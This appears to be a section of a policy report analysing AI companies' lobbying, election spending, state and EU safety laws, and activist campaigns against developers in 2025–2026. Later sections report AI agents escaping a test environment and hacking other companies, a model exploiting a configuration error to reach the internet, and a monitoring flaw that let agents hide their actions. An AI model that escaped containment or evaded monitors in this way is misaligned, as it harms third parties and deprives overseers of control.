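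Only part of this money went to lobbying on safety. Anthropic's filing also lists export controls, children's safety online and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The filings do not show which side either company took.

### The elections of November 2026

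AI money also went into the congressional elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks wanted opposite things. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, favours light national regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, favours stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals:

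| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that the AI networks modelled themselves on. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was favoured, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

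The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary in June. They spent $21.3 million on the race by Sledge's count. NDTV Profit puts the total slightly higher, with $8 million spent against Bores and $15 million for him. He lost despite having more money behind him. The result may discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws, but it also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again.

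The November results favoured regulation more clearly. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major AI laws in California and Colorado. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centres shaped several important races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). The network also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

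Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the committees' accounts show that Public First outspent its rival. His claim is stronger if one counts all political donations by AI investors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and Brockman and his wife $50 million, mostly to Republicans. Those sums probably overlap with Leading the Future's budget and served many purposes besides AI policy.

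### Access to officials

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss, as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13. In 2023, industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, and 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

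Companies can have good access to lawmakers and still not influence the law. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The forums produced no comprehensive AI law, which may have suited some of the companies present, but Congress passes few major laws on any subject.

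Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. There was little regulation to capture, and the experts named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would have disagreed about what the public interest required. Most feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see a more serious problem. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. The list is a useful catalogue of tactics, but a company's complaints about regulation don't show that it has changed a rule. Articles about negotiations and summits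 are also likely to contain such complaints.

One worry is that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. Public comments alone therefore do not seem to give companies control over what agencies know.

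The data leave out private meetings, where a company needs citations less, and cover what commenters supplied but not what officials used. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. An agency may quote a company at length mainly to protect itself in court.

### Safety laws in California and New York

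California's SB 1047 shows that AI developers can change the text of a bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to guard against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. In July, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned new state agency and to stop the state from punishing companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely made both changes in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

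Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. The veto gave the bill's opponents what they wanted, but prominent academics and Democratic members of Congress had also criticized the bill, and an official with no ties to industry could have shared Newsom's objection. The August amendments are better evidence of influence because they closely followed one company's requests.

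A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The law contains only a small part of this idea. It lets a company report incidents under a federal standard instead if California recognizes that standard as equivalent.

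New York's RAISE Act lost more before becoming law. The first version, from March 2025, included independent audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators removed both before passing the bill in June. The June version still banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

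Hochul signed the bill, although industry groups had asked her to veto it. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law. The opponents' main achievement was to turn a bill that could have stopped a release into a law that mostly requires disclosure.

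Audits remain part of state AI policy. Illinois has an AI audit law, SB 315, and two California proposals would build on the same idea. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. SB 813, as introduced, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have some protection against lawsuits for damages. AB 1405 would be hard to explain as a favour to industry. SB 813 could raise safety standards, but it could also protect developers while demanding little of them if the private bodies competed for their business.

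### Attempts to override state laws

Once states began to pass AI laws, much of the industry sought federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, as did many Republican governors, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

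Supporters then failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order cannot repeal state laws, but it may deter legislators from passing new ones. It did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. According to UA.News, preemption was still a key dispute between the AI committees in November 2026.

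The failed ban is the strongest American evidence against full capture, because wealthy companies and investors wanted it and almost no senator would vote for it. But Congress has not passed a binding safety law of its own, so developers face no national standard stricter than the states'.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both general-purpose models and particular uses of AI. During the negotiations, the French start-up Mistral sought an exemption from the act's requirements. Its lobbyists included Cédric O, a former senior French official who had helped found the company. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies also tried to broaden the exception for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Open-source models did get lighter treatment, but the final act kept duties for general-purpose models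 and stricter ones for the most powerful.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Civil-society groups complained that developers had been given better access to the drafting than them, and that the third draft made it largely optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights. The final code still requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

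That same month, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main remaining duties. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. It did propose postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, and the EU has since delayed them. The companies therefore got much of what they asked for, but the technical standards needed for compliance were also late, which would have been a reason for delay even without lobbying.

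Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this is a far greater threat than New York's $1 million penalty. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use this power against a company with important allies in national governments or in Washington.

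### Why developers ask for rules

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models. Anthropic has endorsed a state law that binds it and pays for political work in favour of regulation. These examples suggest that AI companies do not resist every rule, but the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues disagreed about why companies support regulation.

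One observer thought that some companies sincerely believed public safety should come first. Another suspected that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Lyon and Salant make a similar argument about companies that have already made concessions. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

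Anthropic's record fits both accounts. It supported SB 53, but that bill requires the kind of safety framework the company had already published voluntarily, and a company's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule would require it to change what it does. SB 1047 would have required more of Anthropic, which asked for weaker enforcement before giving the bill qualified approval. Yet Anthropic also opposed the federal ban on state laws, when silence would have been easier and would have left it with fewer rules to follow.

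Some also suspect that large developers want heavy regulation because small competitors could not afford to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and that calls for regulation therefore lead to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case against a central government regulator. The danger is real in principle, but recent American laws do not show it. The main duties of both SB 53 and the signed RAISE Act apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they spare the start-ups that large developers would be trying to keep out.

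The White House accord of September 2026 can be read in the same two ways. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and external audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae. In its favour, the companies accepted external audits, which neither California nor New York had required. A developer that fears losing customers if it alone is careful also has good reason to want its competitors to make the same promise.

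But the companies would have had reason to sign even if they only wanted to forestall regulation. Nobody can enforce the accord, and it came when, by POGO's count, lobbying was rising and regulation was becoming more likely. It covers most of the leading American developers, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter rules most when a whole industry joined. It will be much more plausible that the companies signed in good faith if they publish their auditors' findings and support a law that makes audits compulsory. Citing the accord as a reason for Congress not to act would make it look like an attempt to avoid such a law.

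### Lobbying where nothing needs approval

The regulator in Daubanes and Rochet's theory examines one project, knows how harmful it is and can stop it. AI developers in the United States rarely face such a regulator. They lobby legislators and governors about rules for all future models, and if no rules pass, they may release what they like.

The most important difference from the model is that an AI developer can go ahead when officials do nothing. A company in the model needs approval, so it has to pay for a favourable decision, while an AI developer only needs to block new rules. A federal bill has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which means 41 senators can block it.

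The potential gain is also larger, because one law covers many projects. In the running example, if i is 40, swaying the regulator would cost 32 per project and bring an expected gain of 30, so the industry would not try. Now suppose a proposed law would create an honest regulator for ten such projects. The law would cost the industry an expected 300 in lost profits, so the industry could justify spending up to that amount to block it. An industry may therefore find it worthwhile to prevent the creation of a regulator even when capturing an existing one would cost more than it gained.

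This extension makes blocking a law look easier than it is. A law that affects a whole industry attracts more attention than a single permit, and a legislature has many members, who also have to please voters. The model also assumes a single industry, but Anthropic and some of OpenAI's leaders have funded opposing sides, so their combined spending is a poor predictor of how far policy will move.

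The model fits a governor better than a legislature, because a governor decides alone on a particular text. The industry made some of its clearest gains at that stage, with the veto of SB 1047 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act. It lost when 100 senators had to vote openly on overriding state laws. Two governors are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast is what one would expect if one person in private negotiations is easier to influence than a large body voting in public.

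Expert agencies have a growing role. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy. The European Commission can demand information from developers and restrict a dangerous AI model. But developers don't need approval from either agency before releasing a model. The June version of the RAISE Act came closer to the regulator in the theoretical model because it would have banned releases that posed unreasonable risks, but the final version does not include that ban.

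The assumption that the regulator knows the harm fits AI badly, because developers run most of the tests and decide what to disclose. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies withheld important details about their models and training data. Laws requiring disclosure would help, even if they cannot stop a release.

### The price of influence

The developers spend very little on lobbying compared with what they earn. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic almost $17 billion, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI spent about 15 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue, and Anthropic about 12 cents. Leading the Future's election spending of at least $54 million equals roughly half a day of OpenAI's revenue.

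Revenue overstates what is at stake, because the gain from lobbying in the model is profit, and OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter. The gain also depends on how burdensome the rules are. Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer very little, so avoiding SB 53 would not have been worth much. Legislators have been most willing to give up rules that would delay a new AI model by several months, which could cost a developer billions.

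Companies may also spend little because more money would achieve nothing, so a small budget does not prove that influence is cheap. The Senate vote suggests that no realistic sum would have bought a ten-year ban on state laws. Influence probably became more expensive in 2026, when two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll, as reported by NDTV Profit, thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

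Developers seem able to weaken a bill or block a federal one for sums they hardly notice, but their spending has not got popular state laws repealed. This influence is substantial but well short of full capture. It is strongest over rules that could stop a release, which would come closest to an expert regulator's power to reject a bad project.

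## What pressure campaigns have obtained from AI developers

AI developers can weaken rules that would stop a release, so people who want to hold back a dangerous model have good reason to press the developers directly. Campaigners did so repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. They obtained some disclosures and may have contributed to a few promises, but there is no good evidence yet that a campaign has stopped or delayed a model.

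### A late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. It had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report its risk assessments publicly and to say whether outsiders such as governments took part in testing. Google published a brief safety document, called a model card, 22 days after the release and details of specific tests on 28 April, according to TIME. Neither named an outside tester.

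PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, took up the case. Its protest in London that summer attracted only a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Volunteers also emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when.

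Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The clearest result of the letter was Google's disclosure to TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had received it only after its release. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* points out that Google had not answered when reporters asked about the institute in April.

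Google published a safety report for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, when it released the model in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers but identifies the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". The AI newsletter thezvi carried a complaint that nobody could check whether these evaluators were reputable. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3. Google therefore acted on some of the letter's demands for that model, though this doesn't show that it accepted them as lasting rules. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* covers its releases up to November 2026 but gives only the date of each card's last update, so it can't show whether later cards came out on time.

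PauseAI deserves only part of the credit. According to Fortune (2025), Google called a fuller report "forthcoming" on 2 April 2025, months before the letter. EU obligations for general-purpose models also took effect in August 2025, and the Gemini 3 report uses the term "systemic risk", which comes from those rules. The campaign probably did prompt Google to name its testers, but the law explains the punctual report at least as well.

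Other developers had similar or worse records. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, 22 days after releasing it, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Activists with few resources may reasonably choose a nearby target, but this doesn't put the most pressure on the least careful company.

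### OpenAI's restructuring and its critics

Several non-profits opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from the control of the non-profit that founded it. In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company announced that the non-profit would keep control. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, but all but one of the non-profit's board members also sit on the board of the business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. With that much overlap, the non-profit can hardly act as an independent check.

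The attorneys general could have challenged the plan in court, so they probably had far more power over OpenAI than the campaigners did. The campaigners may have influenced the outcome by persuading the attorneys general, but that would be public politics in Baron's sense, not activists replacing an official.

During the dispute, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that works on AI laws, says in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* that a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinner time with a subpoena for all his private communications about SB 53, the California safety law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a nearly identical demand that covered its communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder.

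OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk, whose side Encode had taken. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that a lawyer for the company said it wanted to expose conflicts of interest. Whether a rival funds a critic is a fair question, and Daubanes and Rochet themselves warned that competitors might capture activists, but a list of donors would answer that question. Demanding everything a campaigner has written about a bill goes much further and could make legislators and journalists reluctant to talk to such groups.

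The burden also falls more heavily on small groups. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). He said insurers refused to cover the group after news reports about the subpoena. Like the lawsuit against Greenpeace, the subpoena makes criticism more expensive, whether or not the criticism is accurate.

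Despite the subpoena, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The law requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it complies with the law and assesses its models under an older internal policy. But that policy has no separate category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project's analysis in Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

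The accusation remains unproven, but it shows how a disclosure law can help a very small group. Johnston only had to compare two sets of public documents, whereas showing that Astra was dangerous would have taken experts and access to the model. The possible fine also gives the complaint more weight than bad publicity alone would.

### A boycott over a military contract

In late February 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI secured a contract to supply AI for classified military networks. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on 28 February, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*.

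An online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reports that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants by early March, and it later claimed 2.5 million. These totals include people who only pledged to leave or shared the campaign on social media, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

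When OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the military deal, he said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The boycott cannot have won those terms, because they came before most of it. Altman later admitted that the company had rushed the deal and that its announcement looked opportunistic, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Acknowledges Mistakes in Military Contract Announcement*, but that is far less than giving up the contract.

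According to Common Dreams, QuitGPT argued that OpenAI was vulnerable because it was losing market share and a lot of money. Users can also switch chatbots more easily than most people can change banks. But if all 2.5 million people had been paying $20 a month and had left for good, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter, equal to 1.5 per cent of its revenue between July and September.

A loss of $600 million a year could still exceed the profit on one military contract, so a credible threat of that size might have worked if OpenAI had expected it before signing. The same threat would matter far less to a decision about a new flagship model, since most of the company's future revenue may depend on that model. A boycott over AI safety would also have to persuade customers to give up the model they find most useful because of a danger most of them cannot observe.

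Users' anger over OpenAI's military deal may have persisted. ChatGPT uninstalls were 132 per cent higher in April than a year earlier and 413 per cent higher in May, according to FeedBagel's *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum as Users Protest OpenAI's Military Deal*. However, the boycott may not explain the whole rise, because an app that has gained many users will also lose more of them in an ordinary month.

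### What employees can achieve

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist the military's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI made its deal with the military anyway, and Google later signed one too, even though developers depend on researchers they can't easily replace. One would expect that dependence to give staff more influence than customers. The researcher Alex Turner spent months trying to prevent Google's deal from inside the company and then resigned, as he recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. His account gives only one side, but the outcome isn't in dispute.

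OpenAI's staff had more success protesting Greg Brockman's election donations, but a donation by one executive is much easier to give up than a government contract that rivals are ready to take.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). No NGO ran this campaign against a company, and the signatories did not ask their employers to stop anything, so OpenAI could welcome the idea without giving up much. It said the world would need to slow AI at some point and that it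 hoped to contribute to government-led work (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

### Who caused the pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after protesters had marched outside its offices, though the pauses may not have been a victory for them. Stop the AI Race, the group behind several of the marches, wanted every major developer to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. Its organizer counted nearly 200 marchers in San Francisco in March, and about 400 took part on 11 July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

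OpenAI gave a different reason for each pause. In July its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, tightened its security and resumed on 1 October.

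The way the September pause ended supports OpenAI's explanation. It ended once engineers had repaired the defences, although no other developer had made the matching commitment that the protesters' condition required from all of them. A company giving in to protesters would more likely have announced terms that answered their demand. Anthropic likewise said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, so an incident again explains the timing better than a march does.

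Campaigners may still have had some indirect influence. A company that expects criticism has more reason to stop after an accident, and years of argument about pauses may have made it easier for managers to consider one. But the companies also had reason to fear lawsuits, lost customers and further break-ins, any of which might have been enough to make them stop.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, within nine hours, the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development. Their endorsements are harder to explain. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went first, with an essay that cited the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Days before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic was also preparing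 to sell shares to the public, and an analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said investors were paying for its reputation for safety.

The protesters had been asking for something similar, but street protests were not at their height. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports that only dozens marched there five days later. Hassabis had also told an interviewer in January, before that year's marches, that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined (transcript in Shapira, *Special Report*). The incidents and the employees' warnings seem to have mattered more than the marches. A public call for a slower pace is also much weaker than the promise Stop the AI Race wanted, because nobody can say exactly when a company has gone back on such a call.

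### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Amodei also proposed that developers bring in permanent outside evaluators. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. His pledge is specific enough that people can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher for three weeks. They discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. On 16 November the company announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of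 the first pilot and of Apollo's new assessment differ considerably:

| | METR and Redwood, July to August | Apollo, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | one researcher each | a team of six |
| Length | three weeks | four months |
| Access | internal code, documents and some technical staff | selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the public sees | a broad summary of a 61-page report | two reports |
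| Redactions by OpenAI | the evaluators could not disclose them | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The new terms are clearly better, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI chooses what to show Apollo for each question, whereas an employee with similar access could look around more freely. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may extend the access later, so it is fairer to call the pledge partly kept than broken.

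OpenAI presented the assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord gave the company a reason to act unrelated to activists, so campaigners can claim at most that they helped make outside scrutiny a normal expectation.

### How long promises last

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company had written the pledge itself, and no contract or law required the company to keep it.

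The Amazon soy moratorium cost traders little until the state tax laws changed, but Anthropic's pledge would have hurt the company as soon as it applied, because a pause would have let competitors move ahead. Such a promise is likely to last only if someone can penalize the company for withdrawing it or if its competitors make the same promise.

Independent comparisons can at least make it harder for developers to abandon a promise unnoticed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out which tests for dangerous abilities, such as simulated hacking exercises, each developer has disclosed, and how much detail it gave about its methods. Outsiders can use this to compare the companies' openness, but not to judge whether a company ran the tests well or acted on a worrying result.

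### What outsiders can see

AI models are much more opaque than the Brent Spar was. Greenpeace knew where the buoy was and what Shell planned to do with it, but activists often don't know that an unreleased model exists. A safety report published on release day comes too late to help them oppose the release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so even a perfect report at release would not have warned anyone. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

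Employees could tell the public more, but they risk legal trouble by doing so. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London have objected to the company's legally binding limits on what they may say. Laws that require incident reports and protect whistleblowers reduce this problem somewhat. Evaluators inside a company could reduce it more, because they can examine a model while it is still being trained. But they help activists only if they are allowed to publish before the company has decided what to do.

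With so little information, activists could easily attack a harmless model. Google found in tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's danger thresholds, although it set off an early warning for cyberattacks. Outside testers' results on chemical, biological and nuclear risks agreed with Google's. If these findings are right, a campaign that had stopped either model because of those dangers would have repeated the mistake over the Brent Spar. However, Google set the thresholds itself, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests.

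PauseAI's letter avoided this problem by asking for information. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, Google lost very little by having to explain how it knew. If it was not, the explanation could have given campaigners a reason to go further. A demand to halt all training, by contrast, covers harmless models as well as harmful ones. Its supporters would answer that the danger comes from the race as a whole, much as Greenpeace objected more to the precedent than to one buoy. They then have to defend a rule for the whole industry, and evidence about any single model matters less.

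Letters and reports also cost little to produce. The Midas Project produces them with one employee and PauseAI with volunteers. Campaigns of that size can make a developer explain itself, but they are far too small to make it give up a product worth billions.

### Whether restraint helps rivals

The main objection to campaigns against individual AI developers is that a company that slows down may fall behind a less careful one. In the running example, stopping a bad project is worth 80 to society and costs the activists 40. If a rival has more than an even chance of doing the same harm instead, the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The campaign could make matters worse if the rival takes fewer precautions.

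Axios describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each gain 60 if both race and 90 if both pause, since a disaster becomes less likely. If only one races, it gains 120 and the other gains 30. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would gain more if they both paused than if they both raced. Activists could make one developer pause alone by threatening it with a loss of more than 30, but the other would then keep racing and gain 120.

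Stop the AI Race demands that each company promise to pause if the other does, which is meant to remove the risk of pausing alone. If one company makes this promise and each can see what the other is doing, the second must choose between a joint pause worth 90 and a joint race worth 60, so it will pause. The first company risks nothing, because its promise doesn't apply if the other refuses. Activists therefore need much less pressure to obtain a conditional promise than to make one company stop by itself.

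But the promise works only if it includes every serious competitor and nobody can race in secret, since racing in secret would still bring a gain of 120. President Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns with the words "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap. It is also far from clear that Chinese developers would slow down voluntarily. TheWrap reports that some critics suspect the rules Amodei wants would protect Anthropic's position against smaller companies.

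PauseAI offers a different defence, that pressing companies can help bring about a law. It says it wanted to hold Google to its word partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation", and Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working". A broken promise supports that argument. But if activists mainly punish developers that made commitments, others will learn to make none, unless campaigners also press companies that have promised nothing.

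A law in one country would remove part of the rivalry by binding every developer there, but foreign competitors could continue. An international pause would need inspectors who could detect a secret training run in California or China. Those inspectors would need considerably more access than OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo.
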